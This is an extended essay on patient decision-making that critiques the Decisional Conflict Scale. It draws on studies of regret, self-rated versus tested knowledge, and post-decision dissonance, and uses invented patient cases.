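In a moral dilemma, conflict may be appropriate even after the decision. Ellen, another invented person, has to decide whether doctors should keep her unconscious father on a ventilator. He once made her promise never to let machines keep him alive. Last month, he told her he would put up with anything to meet his first grandchild, who is due in the spring. The doctors think recovery is unlikely but possible. An aid could explain the odds and help her write down what he said and when, and a nurse or chaplain could make sure she does not face the decision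 alone. Even if she were informed, supported and clear about what matters, she could still feel torn.

She feels conflicted because she will have to go against something her father asked of her. If she felt entirely at ease, she might have forgotten one of his two requests. *(Re)Conceptualising ‘good’ proxy decision-making for research*, a synthesis of literature on people who decide on someone else's behalf, describes a study in which people deciding for intensive care patients scored higher on uncertainty than on any other subscale. It also reports an argument that conflict is not always harmful, because it can promote appropriate deliberation.

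Ellen's suffering does her father no good, and a doctor could reasonably ease it by offering a recommendation and sharing responsibility for the choice. Persuading her that one of the requests did not count is different, though either approach might lower her score by the same amount.

### Options on a par

Colin's case raises the question of what it means for neither option to be better. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that the options need not be exactly equal, although that is the natural assumption.

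Her argument begins with a small improvement to one option. Suppose Colin thinks neither surgery nor surveillance is better for him, and the hospital then offers to shorten the stay after surgery by one night. If the two options had been exactly equal, this would make surgery better. But it would be strange for one night less in hospital to settle a choice between the risk of incontinence and years of living with cancer, so the options were probably not equal.

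On Chang's view, the two options can still be compared. A form of surgery that left nearly everyone incontinent would clearly be worse than surveillance, so those two are comparable. Suppose that surgery is then improved in tiny steps, each of which slightly lowers the risk of incontinence, until it is the operation that Colin can actually have. Chang thinks it implausible that any one of these steps could make two comparable options incomparable. If none does, Colin's surgery and surveillance are comparable, though neither is better and they are not equal. She calls such options *on a par*. Her own example compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity.

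The argument is controversial. Reasoning by tiny steps is risky, because it also seems to show that nobody goes bald by losing one hair at a time. The philosopher John Broome has argued that in such cases it is vague which option is better. A simpler possibility is that one treatment is better for Colin and he hasn't worked out which. If so, the shorter stay might still not settle his choice.

These explanations have different implications for a decision aid. If Colin is only ignorant of which treatment is better, he could in principle find out through more information or reflection, so some of his uncertainty can be resolved. If the treatments are on a par, neither is best, so nothing he could learn about them as they are would show that one is. He might understand his situation perfectly and still disagree with the item "I am clear about what choice is best for me". The DCS cannot record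 his confidence that there is no best choice.

Chang also holds that when options are on a par, a person can commit to one of them and so give himself a reason to prefer it. Colin might resolve to be someone who lives with the cancer and gets on with other things. If she is right, he could legitimately become sure without learning anything new. A lower score afterwards would not show that he had deceived himself or that the aid had revealed the right answer.

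Aids should not tell everyone that their options are evenly matched just because some people's options are on a par. Derek, who has avoided the leaflets, also cannot say which treatment is better, and if an aid told him that they were evenly matched, he might pick one without finding out what they involve. For a man with low-risk cancer, the message could be false, because guidelines prefer surveillance.

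### Does conflict lead to regret?

Despite these cases, a defender of the goal could argue that if conflicted patients later regret their choices, lowering their conflict might prevent that regret.

*More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* (Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues, 2016) analysed 258 pairs of patients and family doctors at 17 Canadian clinics. Patients filled in the DCS immediately after a consultation. Two weeks later, research assistants gave them the Decision Regret Scale by telephone. Its five statements include "It was the right decision" and "the choice did me a lot of harm". Scores run from 0 (no regret) to 100, and the average was 11.7. The researchers counted scores of 30 or more as moderate to strong regret.

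| DCS score after the consultation | Patients | No regret | Mild regret | Moderate to strong regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25 | 201 | 97 (48%) | 87 (43%) | 17 (9%) |
| 25 or more | 50 | 11 (22%) | 28 (56%) | 11 (22%) |

In one study, patients with decisional conflict had 3.42 times the odds of being in a higher category of regret (95 percent confidence interval 1.79 to 6.52), after adjustment for the patient's age and education and the doctor's sex and training. The researchers concluded that the results justify efforts to identify and reduce conflict.

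The association is probably real, and it gives clinicians a reason to take notice of conflicted patients. But 17 of the 28 patients with moderate to strong regret had low conflict scores, so a clinic that followed up only conflicted patients would have missed most of them. Two weeks is also a short time for a bad outcome to occur, as the researchers acknowledge.

It is less clear that conflict causes regret, since a hard choice can produce both. In *When a Patient Regrets Having Undergone a Carefully and Jointly Considered Treatment*, Selby, Aquina and Pawlik (2020) describe a patient who chose mastectomy to avoid radiotherapy and later wished she had chosen the less disfiguring operation with radiotherapy. They treat regret as a consequence of choosing between several reasonable options. Such a patient might well have been torn beforehand, but making her feel surer would not have made the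 mastectomy less disfiguring.

The questionnaires also overlap, since the DCS asks people whether they are satisfied with their decision and the regret scale asks whether it was right and wise. *Latent Profiles of Decision Regret and Associated Factors Among Patients*, a study of cancer patients with long-term vein-access devices, makes this point about its own results and recommends measuring conflict before the decision and regret later. Becerra-Perez and colleagues measured regret later, but they measured conflict after the decision, so someone who already disliked the choice when leaving the clinic could score high on both.

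Two people also rated recordings of the consultations for how much the doctor involved the patient. Their ratings were not associated with regret (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.60 to 1.75). Most of the doctors did little to involve patients, so the study could not show what a much better consultation would achieve. Still, regret was associated with how patients said they felt and not with the observers' ratings, as we would expect if some people simply take a gloomier view of their decisions.

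Randomized trials provide a better test because they change how people decide and then measure whether regret changes too. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), the latest edition of the Cochrane review that Kaltoft and colleagues used, pooled regret results from 22 studies with 3,707 participants. Regret was 1.23 points lower with an aid than with usual care (confidence interval 3.05 points lower to 0.59 higher), and the reviewers concluded that there was no difference.

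A rough calculation suggests that the trial results count against a strong causal link between conflict and regret. In *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, a Canadian survey, a conflict score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 9 more points of regret. If conflict caused all of that difference, an aid that lowered conflict by half a standard deviation should lower regret by about 4.5 points, which is outside the interval from the trials. The survey covered a different population, and regret in many trials may have been too low to fall much further. A smaller effect remains possible, but the trials give little support for lowering conflict to prevent regret.

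### What the field counts as success

The same Cochrane review indicates what researchers look for when they judge an aid. It covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions:

| Outcome, compared with usual care | Effect of decision aids | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (0 to 100) | 11.90 points higher | 107 |
| Feeling uninformed (DCS subscale) | 10.02 points lower | 58 |
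| Unclear values (DCS subscale) | 7.86 points lower | 55 |
| Choices that were informed and matched the person's values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 |

One step on one item changes the score on a three-item subscale by 8.3 points. The average effect on feeling uninformed is therefore a little more than one step on one item, such as moving from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree" on knowing the risks. The effect on unclear values is slightly less than one step. The reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as high for both effects and moderate for choices that match informed values.

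The reviewers list feeling informed and having clear values among their primary outcomes, and confidence in the decision only as a secondary one. This is consistent with the developers' reply to Nelson and colleagues, since the main results concern gaps that an aid can fill rather than certainty itself. Knowledge is also prominent in the review, and nearly twice as many trials measured it as measured either subscale. But far more trials measured whether people felt clear about their values than whether their choices matched those values.

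A decision aid can help people choose in line with their values without lowering their decisional conflict. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, studied an exercise that infers what matters to people from the trade-offs they make, adapting later questions to earlier answers. The exercise improved the match between people's values and their choices, but it was not associated with greater reported clarity or less decisional conflict. Researchers who used only the DCS would have missed this improvement.

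## Feeling informed and being informed

*Feeling informed* is a patient's own rating of how much he knows about the options, while *measured knowledge* is the share of factual questions about the decision that he answers correctly. A patient who agrees with "I know the benefits of each option" is reporting that he feels informed. A researcher can find out whether he is right only by asking him what the benefits are.

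Karschuck, Kessler and colleagues (2026), in *An online decision aid for patients with prostate cancer*, put five such questions to German patients:

1. Without treatment, how many men with early-stage prostate cancer eventually die of it? (Most die of something else.)
2. How much does waiting a few months to decide hurt most men's chances of survival? (A little or not at all.)
3. Which treatment is more likely to cause bowel problems in the first few years? (Radiation.)
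4. Which is more likely to cause problems with erections? (Both equally.)
5. Which is more likely to cause dripping or leaking urine? (Surgery.)

Each question has three possible answers, so a man who guessed every time would average 1.7 out of 5. Alan, who compared the treatments, would probably get four or five right. Brian, who thought it dangerous to leave the cancer alone, would probably get the first two wrong. He knows nothing about radiotherapy and would have to guess at the third and fourth. He might get the fifth wrong because the surgeon assured him he would be fine. Yet both men would strongly agree that they know the options, benefits and risks, so both would score 0, the best possible score, on the DCS subscale for feeling informed.

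### The DECISIONS survey

Brian is invented, but many real patients seem to misjudge their knowledge as he does. *How does feeling informed relate to being informed?* (Sepucha, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2010) used data from DECISIONS, a telephone survey of American adults aged 40 and over. The 2,575 participants had all made at least one of nine common decisions in the previous two years, about medication (for high blood pressure, high cholesterol or depression), screening (for colorectal, breast or prostate cancer) or surgery (for cataracts, worn knees or hips, or back pain). They rated how informed they felt from 0 to 10 and then answered four or five factual questions about the decision.

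Thirty-six percent rated themselves 10 ("extremely well-informed"), 30 percent rated themselves 8 or 9, and 33 percent rated themselves 7 or less. The researchers tested whether people with higher knowledge scores were more likely to give themselves a 10. An odds ratio of 1 would mean knowledge made no difference.

| Type of decision | Odds ratio for feeling extremely well informed | 95% confidence interval |
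|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 0.63 to 1.42 |
| Cancer screening | 0.58 | 0.33 to 1.02 |
| Medication | 0.99 | 0.54 to 1.83 |
| Surgery | 3.07 | 0.90 to 10.54 |

Overall, knowledge had no detectable relationship with feeling extremely well informed. The estimates for screening and surgery point in opposite directions, but both intervals include 1, so neither association is reliable on its own. The evidence that the two differ from each other is a little stronger. In a rough calculation that treats the groups as independent, the odds ratio for surgery is 5.3 times the one for screening, with an interval from about 1.4 to 20. But this compares the two most extreme of three results, which makes a large difference more likely.

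If the contrast is real, experience could explain it. Someone who has had a knee replaced finds out how long recovery takes, while someone whose mammogram was clear may never learn how often mammograms miss a cancer. Feeling informed might therefore be a better guide to knowledge for surgery than the overall figure suggests. But Brian gives his rating before the operation, so this would not help him.

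In an earlier conference paper on the same data, *How does feeling informed relate to actually being informed?* (Sepucha, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2008), the team estimated that 48 percent of patients overestimated their knowledge, 31 percent judged it accurately and 21 percent underestimated it. These figures are harder to interpret than the odds ratios because there is no natural way to decide whether a rating of 8 out of 10 matches three correct answers out of five.

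The survey also has weaknesses that could hide a real relationship. People answered up to two years after the decision, and someone who knew the facts at the time could have forgotten them but still remember feeling well informed. A test of four or five questions is imprecise. A person who could answer 60 percent of all possible questions about a decision would get two or fewer out of five right almost a third of the time. In a companion paper, *Patients' knowledge about 9 common health conditions*, the researchers acknowledge that their questions did not cover everything relevant and may have tested skill with numbers more than knowledge.

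### Who feels well informed

For all three types of decision, patients who trusted their doctor were more likely to feel extremely well informed. In the conference analysis, the odds of feeling informed were 2.64 times as high for patients with complete trust (interval 1.80 to 3.87). For medication and screening, people with less education or lower incomes were also more likely to feel extremely well informed.

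Black participants felt better informed than white participants in the conference analysis (odds ratio 1.60), but the companion paper reports that they knew less about screening and medication, even after adjustment for other demographic factors. Their doctors may have told them less, so they had less reason to think there was more to know. Whatever the reason, a hospital that judged its communication by how informed patients felt could conclude that it had done best with the patients who knew least.

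Other studies have mostly found a weak relationship rather than none. Hoffman, Elmore and colleagues surveyed 1,452 American adults for *Knowledge and values for cancer screening decisions*. Most felt well informed about cancer screening, but most answered only about half the factual questions correctly, and a majority greatly overestimated the lifetime risk of getting cancer or dying from it. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a Romanian study of consent forms, found a moderate correlation between patients' ratings of their own comprehension and their test results. Even among healthcare providers in Jordan, self-rated and tested knowledge of breast cancer detection correlated at only 0.19, according to *Knowledge, attitudes, and practice in breast cancer early detection*. O'Connor found a similar correlation, 0.16, between knowledge and low conflict in 1995.

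A relationship of this size is of little use for spotting uninformed patients. In the Dutch study *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan*, researchers classed pregnant women's choices to have the scan as informed or uninformed. The median DCS score was 12.5 in the informed group and 18.8 in the uninformed group. The difference was statistically significant, but both medians are well below 25, the level O'Connor associates with carrying out decisions. Both groups had a median of 8.3 on the uncertainty subscale.

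### When the two rise together

Decision aids usually make people feel more informed and increase their measured knowledge. *Providing information about options in patient decision aids* (Feldman-Stewart, O'Brien and colleagues, 2013) reviewed randomized trials published through 2010. Compared with usual care, aids raised knowledge by 14 points out of 100 and lowered the score for feeling uninformed by 7. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, which covers a much larger set of trials, found similar changes of about 12 and 10 points.

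More detailed aids had a small advantage over simple ones, raising knowledge by 5 points more (interval 3 to 7, from 14 trials) and lowering feeling uninformed by 3 points more (interval 0 to 5, from nine trials). One trial found the opposite when it gave people with little education an aid on bowel cancer screening with less information, simpler language and pictures. They learned more and felt better informed than people who received the standard information. This result still fits the general pattern, because feeling informed rose with what people understood rather than with how much they had to read.

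These results do not conflict with the DECISIONS survey, because a trial compares the averages of two groups and the survey compared individuals. Suppose that four patients would have the following scores, from 0 to 100, with and without an aid that adds 12 points to everyone's knowledge and 10 to how informed everyone feels:

| Patient | Knowledge without aid | Feeling informed without aid | Knowledge with aid | Feeling informed with aid |
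|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 40 | 60 | 52 | 70 |
| George | 40 | 80 | 52 | 90 |
| Henry | 80 | 60 | 92 | 70 |
| Ian | 80 | 80 | 92 | 90 |
| **Average** | **60** | **70** | **72** | **80** |

A trial would correctly show that the aid improved both scores. But with or without the aid, George feels better informed than Henry and knows far less. Within either condition, a patient's rating does not predict his knowledge, and pooling all eight pairs of scores gives a correlation of only 0.13. People differ in how readily they call themselves well informed, and an aid can raise everyone's rating without removing those differences.

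Averages can also hide which patients changed. A decision aid might teach a great deal to patients who study it and only reassure those who skim it, and the trial would still report average gains in both knowledge and feeling informed.

### An aid that raised only the feeling

In an American trial, patients' average knowledge and their average sense of being informed diverged. *Impact of a web‐based breast cancer surgery decision aid on knowledge* (Schumacher, Hanlon and colleagues, 2026) studied 10 clinics that serve many disadvantaged patients. All the clinics began with usual care, and the researchers randomized when each one started emailing patients a link to the decision aid before they saw the surgeon.

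Patients in the aid group felt better informed, by an estimated 1.36 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (interval 0.18 to 2.55), but their knowledge was not reliably higher. On average, they answered 69.6 percent of five questions correctly, compared with 66.1 percent under usual care, and the adjusted difference was 2.74 points (interval −5.56 to 11.03). Only 44 percent of the aid group had looked at the aid. The difference in feeling informed persisted after the researchers adjusted for whether patients had reviewed any information, so perhaps receiving a link from the clinic was itself reassuring.

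Two other explanations are less troubling. Patients rated how informed they felt before seeing the surgeon but took the knowledge test afterwards, so the surgeon could have taught the usual-care group what the others had already read. The trial could also have missed a useful effect on knowledge. If the aid raised its readers' scores by 12 points but fewer than half of the patients read it, the average gain would be only about 5 points, well inside the interval.

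Schumacher and colleagues see some benefit in the result. They had hoped the aid would make patients more confident in dealing with the surgeon, and a woman who feels informed may speak up when she would otherwise defer to the surgeon. But the same feeling could lead another woman to ask no questions because she thinks she already knows enough.

### Why people misjudge what they know

To rate his own knowledge, a person needs some idea of how much there is to know. A simple model is

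feeling informed = relevant facts he knows / relevant facts he thinks there are

Suppose 20 facts matter to Brian's decision, but he knows four of them and thinks there are five. He would rate himself 80 percent informed, although he knows only 20 percent of the facts, because his rating does not account for the ones he has never heard of.

Harms may be especially easy to overlook. Fricke, Garau and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived versus actual understanding of combination therapies and biomarker-driven treatment*, surveyed European cancer patients, survivors and carers. Of the 985 who answered the questions on combinations of treatments, 195 could name a possible benefit but no harm, and only 55 could name a harm but no benefit. Someone who has heard mostly about a treatment's benefits may feel informed about the treatment as a whole.

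The same researchers report that 25.8 percent of these respondents felt they had received enough information but said their oncologist had never discussed a combination with them. They conclude that patients' ratings misclassify about one patient in four. That conclusion is too strong, because a combination may not have been suitable for some of these patients, and the survey did not test what they knew about their treatment options.

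Trust can also take the place of understanding. Brian may agree that he knows the risks because he believes that his surgeon knows them and would have mentioned anything important. He would then be reporting confidence in the surgeon, which may be justified. The DECISIONS survey found a link between trust and feeling informed, which fits this explanation but does not establish it. Doctors who explain things well probably also earn more trust, and their patients may have known more at the time than they could recall two years later. A fluent explanation can also leave people feeling that they understand more than they do.

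Learning can have the opposite effect. If Brian read a decision aid, then knew eight of the 20 facts and realized that there were 20, his knowledge would have doubled, but by the formula his rating would fall from 80 to 40 percent. In a news report on the DECISIONS survey, ecancer mentions earlier research suggesting that people who know more are more aware of the gaps in their knowledge. A doctor interviewed for *Translation, adaptation, and validation of the Care Coordination Instrument for cancer patients* was reluctant, even as a professional, to agree with the statement "I have a comprehensive understanding about my treatment plan", because "the more informed you are, the more you know your limits".

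This effect could explain the negative estimate for cancer screening, where many people have heard only that early detection saves lives. It cannot be the usual result of using a decision aid, because the trials found that aids make people feel better informed on average. An aid often fills gaps as it reveals them, and a patient who reaches the end may assume he has covered everything. Ratings are most likely to fall among people who, like Brian, start out sure they know enough.

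### Testing knowledge directly

Instead of relying on these ratings, a *decision quality instrument* tests what patients know, records what matters to them, and checks whether the option they chose fits their answers. Sepucha, Feibelmann and colleagues (2014) developed one for colorectal cancer screening, described in *Development and evaluation of a new survey instrument*. They took nine candidate facts from the clinical evidence and focus groups, then asked 27 patients and 16 clinicians to rate them. They added some facts, such as which tests require sedation, and removed others, including a numerical estimate of how much screening improves survival. They trialled 16 questions, dropped those that were too easy or otherwise unsatisfactory, and analysed the remaining 10.

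People who received a decision aid, a DVD and booklet, averaged 84 percent on the questions about screening, compared with 64 percent for people who did not. Doctors averaged 89 percent, and patients from community health centres 41 percent. These differences are good evidence that the questions measure knowledge of screening. The researchers did not calculate Cronbach's alpha, because the questions cover separate facts and a person can know one without knowing another.

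Whether a patient counts as well informed also depends on the pass mark. The researchers set it at the average score of the people who had received the aid, which meant answering at least nine of the 10 questions correctly. The doctors averaged slightly less than nine, so some of them must have failed. Partly because the pass mark was so strict, only 21 percent of the online participants and 2 percent of the clinic patients were both well informed and had a test that matched their goals.

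### Who chooses the facts

The choice of questions is harder to defend than the pass mark. One question asked how many people in 100 die of colon cancer (the answer is three). Only 17 percent of the doctors thought this was essential for patients to know, and 64 percent answered it correctly. Among people who had received the aid, 82 percent were correct, compared with 30 percent of those who had not. This question may mostly measure whether someone has recently used the aid. But the doctors' opinion does not settle what is essential, because it is hard to see how someone could weigh up screening without roughly knowing their risk of dying from the disease.

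Patients also differ in what they want to know. Feldman-Stewart and colleagues note that some men with prostate cancer want to know how likely the cancer is to spread, while others want to know where, because they particularly fear its reaching the brain. The researchers also doubt that a patient is badly informed just because he can't recall a fact that has no bearing on his choice. Alan might lose a mark on a knowledge test for forgetting which treatment causes more bowel problems, even though his decision depended on whether he could live with an untreated cancer.

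The same difficulty arises in the law on informed consent. According to Feldman-Stewart and colleagues, the original standard was to tell patients what doctors agreed they should hear. A later standard was to tell them what a reasonable person in their position would need to know, and a third is to tell them what they individually consider important. A fixed list of questions can meet either of the first two standards but not the third.

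Even a question on an important fact can have a debatable answer. The 880 German men in Karschuck and colleagues' analysis took the same test before and after using the aid. Their average DCS score fell from 37.5 to 20.1, and their average number of correct answers rose from 2.3 to 3.0 out of five. But the share who correctly answered the question about leaking urine fell from 59.2 to 33.8 percent. The aid's videos explained that about 9 in 100 men have severe incontinence after surgery, compared with 4 to 6 in 100 after radiation. Most men then answered that the two treatments were equally likely to cause leaking.

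These men felt better informed but, by the test's standard, had become worse informed about one of the main harms of surgery. They may instead have taken in the figures and thought the difference too small to matter. A man who dreads incontinence might disagree, since the risk after surgery is roughly twice as high. Asking the men for the approximate figures would have shown who had learned the risks and judged them similar, and who had not learned them.

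The other results are also less impressive than the fall in conflict. After using the aid, 57 percent of the men still did not know that waiting a few months does little or no harm, which a frightened patient needs to know before he agrees to treatment. The study had no control group, and the men had seen the questions before using the aid, which could have directed their attention to the answers. In an earlier randomized trial of the same aid with 1,115 patients, the researchers found no significant difference in conflict or knowledge compared with a printed brochure, although they did not measure either until a month later.

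Self-ratings, which Dowie and colleagues prefer, still leave the patient to choose which facts count, and he can't include facts he has never heard of. A better compromise is to test a few facts that nearly any patient would need, such as what the other treatments are and what serious harms each can cause. A clinician who sees a low score should talk to the patient rather than judge his decision by it.

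Clinicians can also check understanding without a fixed test. Fricke and colleagues recommend the *teach-back* method, in which patients explain the plan in their own words. If the surgeon had asked Brian to describe the alternatives to an operation, Brian would have left out radiotherapy, and the surgeon could have seen that he didn't know about it.

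## How committing to a choice reduces doubt

A patient can become surer without learning anything, because making a choice may change how he sees the options. Suppose that Colin, who finds surgery and surveillance almost equally good, chooses surveillance. Everything that attracted him to surgery is now a reason to doubt his decision. He can feel better by concluding that surgery was never such a good idea. Psychologists call this *dissonance reduction*, in which a person who has made a choice comes to see the chosen option as better and the rejected one as worse.

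The idea that committing to a choice reduces doubt comes from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with each other or with their actions. The theory predicts that people's views will shift most towards the option they chose after close decisions, because the rejected option then has the most in its favour. Preference-sensitive decisions are often close, so if the theory is right, patients may report less conflict simply because they have just made a choice.

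### The free-choice experiment

In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), Brehm tested the theory on 225 female students. He told them they were taking part in consumer research and asked them to rate eight products, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, from 1 to 8. As payment, each student could choose one of two products. Brehm had secretly picked the pair so that her ratings were either close or about two to three points apart. He tied up her choice in its box, put it with her belongings and later asked her to rate all eight products again.

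The main result of such an experiment is the *spread*, the rise in the chosen item's rating plus the fall in the rejected item's. Brehm corrected it for the tendency of high and low ratings to drift back towards the middle. The average spread was 0.92 points for close pairs and 0.62 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among students who read reports on the good and bad points of both products after choosing, the spreads were 0.79 for close pairs and 0.11 for the others, a statistically significant difference. Another 30 students received a product as a gift without choosing it, and their corrected ratings of it did not change, so owning a product was not enough to make it more attractive.

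Brehm also considered whether the students changed their ratings to relieve conflict rather than dissonance. By accident, 30 of them had chosen between similar products, such as a toaster and a coffee-maker. When the ratings were close, 88 percent of students with similar products reported some conflict, compared with 63 percent of students with dissimilar ones. But only 27 percent of the students with similar products changed their ratings in the expected direction, compared with 59 percent of the others. Brehm took this to mean that the shift relieves dissonance and not conflict. His evidence is weak because neither difference was statistically significant, but it suggests that the people who are most torn do not always change their views most afterwards.

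*The effects of coherence-based reasoning on betting decisions* (Brownstein, 2003) describes a 1968 test of the theory at a racetrack, in which Knox and Inkster asked people to rate their horse's chance of winning. People who had just placed a bet were more optimistic than people who were about to, a difference that the horses themselves don't explain. In *Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair*, Walker, Arrowood and Younger (1977) found strong support for the same conclusion among visitors to the Canadian National Exhibition. These visitors were about to play, or had just signed up to play, games of pure chance, so they could not have become more confident by studying past performance.

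### How ratings can spread when preferences stay the same

Sharot (2010) notes that researchers have replicated Brehm's results many times. But Chen and Risen argue in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that his method would produce a spread even if nobody's preferences changed.

Suppose a student values a toaster at 5.5 and a lamp at 4.5, but her first ratings are slightly off and she gives both a 5. She chooses the toaster, as she usually would, and then rates both products accurately. The toaster's rating has risen by 0.5 and the lamp's has fallen by 0.5, so the spread is 1, although she likes both as much as before.

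This can happen even if her second ratings contain errors, because those errors are as likely to go one way as the other and average out over many students. The errors in the first ratings do not average out, because the researcher picked two products she had rated equally, and the one she then chooses is probably the one she had underrated. She might sometimes choose the lamp, which would give a spread of −1. If she chose the toaster four times out of five, the average spread would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

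The general argument applies to items whose first ratings differ. If everyone in a group ranks picture A two places above picture B, and their tastes are stable, the average gap should still be two places when they rank the pictures again. But people who go on to choose A probably like it more, relative to B, than people who choose B. The average gap in the second ranking should therefore be more than two places among those who choose A and less than two among those who choose B. In both groups, the chosen picture ranks higher relative to the rejected one, on average, than it did at first.

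Chen and Risen's argument also undermines one of Brehm's precautions. Brehm left out 48 students who had chosen the product they rated lower. He said in a footnote that excluding them could not explain his results, because their ratings had also tended to shift towards the product they chose. But Chen and Risen's argument predicts the same shift. A student who chooses the product she rated lower has probably underrated it, so an honest second rating should be higher.

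The same reasoning applies to a study of four-year-olds by Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007). Each child chose between two of three stickers they had rated equally, then between the rejected sticker and the third one. Only 37 percent chose the rejected sticker, but we should expect only about a third to do so even if rejecting a sticker doesn't put children off it. If a child prefers A to B and so rejects B, only three orders of preference are possible, ABC, ACB and CAB, and B comes before C in just one of them.

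Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, argue that Chen and Risen's proof is mathematically incorrect as stated, although the result holds under narrower conditions. One doubtful step is the assumption that the average gap stays the same. Part of any measured gap is usually luck, so a gap of two places will tend to shrink on a second ranking. However, the assumption held well in Chen and Risen's own experiments. Among students who had not yet made the choice, the average gap changed by about 0.1 places in one experiment and 0.02 in the other.

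### Experiments that remove the artifact

In those experiments, students ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made the choice after the first ranking and before the second, as in the usual method. The others made it only after the second ranking and did not know it was coming, so the choice could not have caused any spread in their rankings.

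| Average spread, in places | Chose before second ranking | Chose after second ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (80 students) | 2.20 | 1.75 | 0.45 |
| Second experiment (100 students) | 1.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

In the first experiment, most of the spread appeared without any choice to cause it, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. But each student made 12 choices between prints and expected to receive only one of the chosen prints, so they had little to rationalize. In the second experiment, students knew they would receive the print they chose. The difference was larger but still just short of significance (*p* = 0.06).

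These results show that the traditional measure is badly inflated, but they don't rule out an effect of choosing. Rough 95 percent confidence intervals for that effect, calculated from the reported averages, run from −0.9 to 1.8 places in the first experiment and from just below 0 to about 2 in the second. Both are consistent with an effect of half a place or more.

Other researchers have removed the artifact with blind-choice experiments, in which people choose without knowing which option is which, so their choice reveals nothing about what they already liked. Alós-Ferrer and Shi report that ratings have spread even in these experiments. Choice-blindness experiments instead lead people to believe that they chose an option they had rejected. Johansson (2013) used this method and concluded that choices can affect later preferences. However, *Do Choices Affect Preferences* found no evidence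 that choosing changed preferences in an experiment that specifically asked participants to compare the items.

In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, a meta-analysis of experiments designed to avoid the artifact, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) concluded that making a choice does change preferences. It is reasonable to accept this conclusion while treating the spreads in older studies as overestimates. Chen and Risen's objection also mostly does not apply to Knox and Inkster's finding, because Knox and Inkster asked each person only once, about the horse he was backing, and did not sort people by which horse that was. However, they compared people who had already bet with different people who were still waiting to bet, some of whom may not have made up their minds.

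### Shifts before the choice

People seem to start rationalizing a choice before they make it, contrary to Festinger's view that they assess their options without systematic bias until they decide and rationalize only afterwards. Tait described an experiment in which people bolstered their preferred option before committing to it, and the psychologists Dan Simon and Keith Holyoak have proposed an explanation for this.

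In the account Brownstein presents, a person's thoughts about a decision form a network in which compatible thoughts strengthen each other and conflicting ones weaken each other. Suppose a man likes the idea of having his cancer removed. Surgery then seems the better choice, so he finds good reports about surgery more believable and good reports about surveillance less believable, which makes surgery seem better still. If he keeps thinking, a slight preference can grow into a clear one without any new information. He would feel that he had been weighing the evidence, and in a sense he would have been.

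Brownstein tested this with a simulated horse race on a website. Participants studied charts on four horses and rated each one's chance of winning on a 15-point scale. He then renamed and reordered the horses so that people could not repeat their earlier answers. Participants gave two more ratings before the bet and another after it. In the 90 usable sets of answers, ratings of the horse that people eventually backed rose from the first rating to the second, perhaps again from the second to the third (*p* < 0.1), and again after the bet. Average ratings of the other three horses stayed about the same.

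Sensible learning could explain why ratings of the chosen horse rose before the bet. Someone who notices on a second reading that a horse has an excellent jockey will raise her rating of it and may well bet on it. If researchers sort the ratings by the eventual bet, the chosen horse's rating will seem to rise steadily, even if every change was justified. Learning could also explain some of the final rise, because participants could look through the charts again just before betting.

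J. Edward Russo and his colleagues asked people who were choosing between options to judge each new piece of information as it arrived, and compared their judgements with those of people who saw the same information without having to form a preference. The people who were choosing tended to interpret new information as favouring whichever option was already ahead.

In Brownstein's later experiments, people bolstered their eventual choice even when they did not expect to bet, and did so more when the task was important and when they knew more about racing. If the same is true of patients, a serious diagnosis and a lot of background reading would not protect them from this bias and might strengthen it.

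### Conflict scores after a decision

Any of these shifts could lower a person's score on the DCS. Someone who now thinks less of the rejected treatment will more easily agree that the best choice is clear, and four of the 16 items are about a decision the person has already made. O'Connor found that people who had accepted or refused a vaccine scored lower than people who had put off the decision. They may have decided sooner because they felt sure, felt sure because they had decided, or both. Either effect would produce the moderate to large gap that researchers cite as evidence for the scale.

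*Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) suggests that the size of the shift may depend on whether people can still change their minds. In the study, photography students who could still swap the prints they had chosen to keep liked them less than students who could not. Students did not expect this option to make any difference.

A man with prostate cancer cannot undo an operation, but if he chooses surveillance he can reconsider at every test. If patients react as the photography students did, men who have had surgery will report less conflict than men on surveillance, even if both groups deliberated equally well. A hospital that compared their scores might wrongly conclude that it was advising the surgical patients better.

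These experiments used prints, products and bets, so they do not prove that committing to a medical treatment lowers conflict scores. The best place to look for a pattern in patients is *Decisional Conflict Scale Findings among Patients and Surrogates Making Health Decisions* (Garvelink, Boland and colleagues, 2019), the second part of a review of 20 years of research on the DCS. It covers the scores from 253 studies, but the first part found that most studies did not report when people filled in the scale.

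The abstract of the second part seems to contradict itself. It concludes that scores were highest at baseline and fell after people made their decisions. But according to its results section, scores tended to increase shortly after the decision, to above 37.4, when people had no decision support. With decision support, scores fell in the short term, but more than six months later they had risen again or stayed the same.

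The two statements could both be true if most of the scores after a decision came from people who had used an aid. The averages at different times may also come from different studies, in which case a rise or fall could partly reflect which patients researchers followed up. The figures also need to be read with caution because the average baseline score for decisions about care planning is 44.8 in the abstract that the journal supplied to a research database, but 30.5 in the version that Garvelink and colleagues deposited at the University of Leeds.

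The review therefore does not support the idea that doubts simply disappear once people commit. If scores do rise after unsupported decisions, some patients may start to worry about what they have given up as soon as they can no longer have it. Others may have decided in a hurry and learned about the drawbacks later. Dissonance reduction could still occur in these patients but be too weak or too slow to offset the new doubts.

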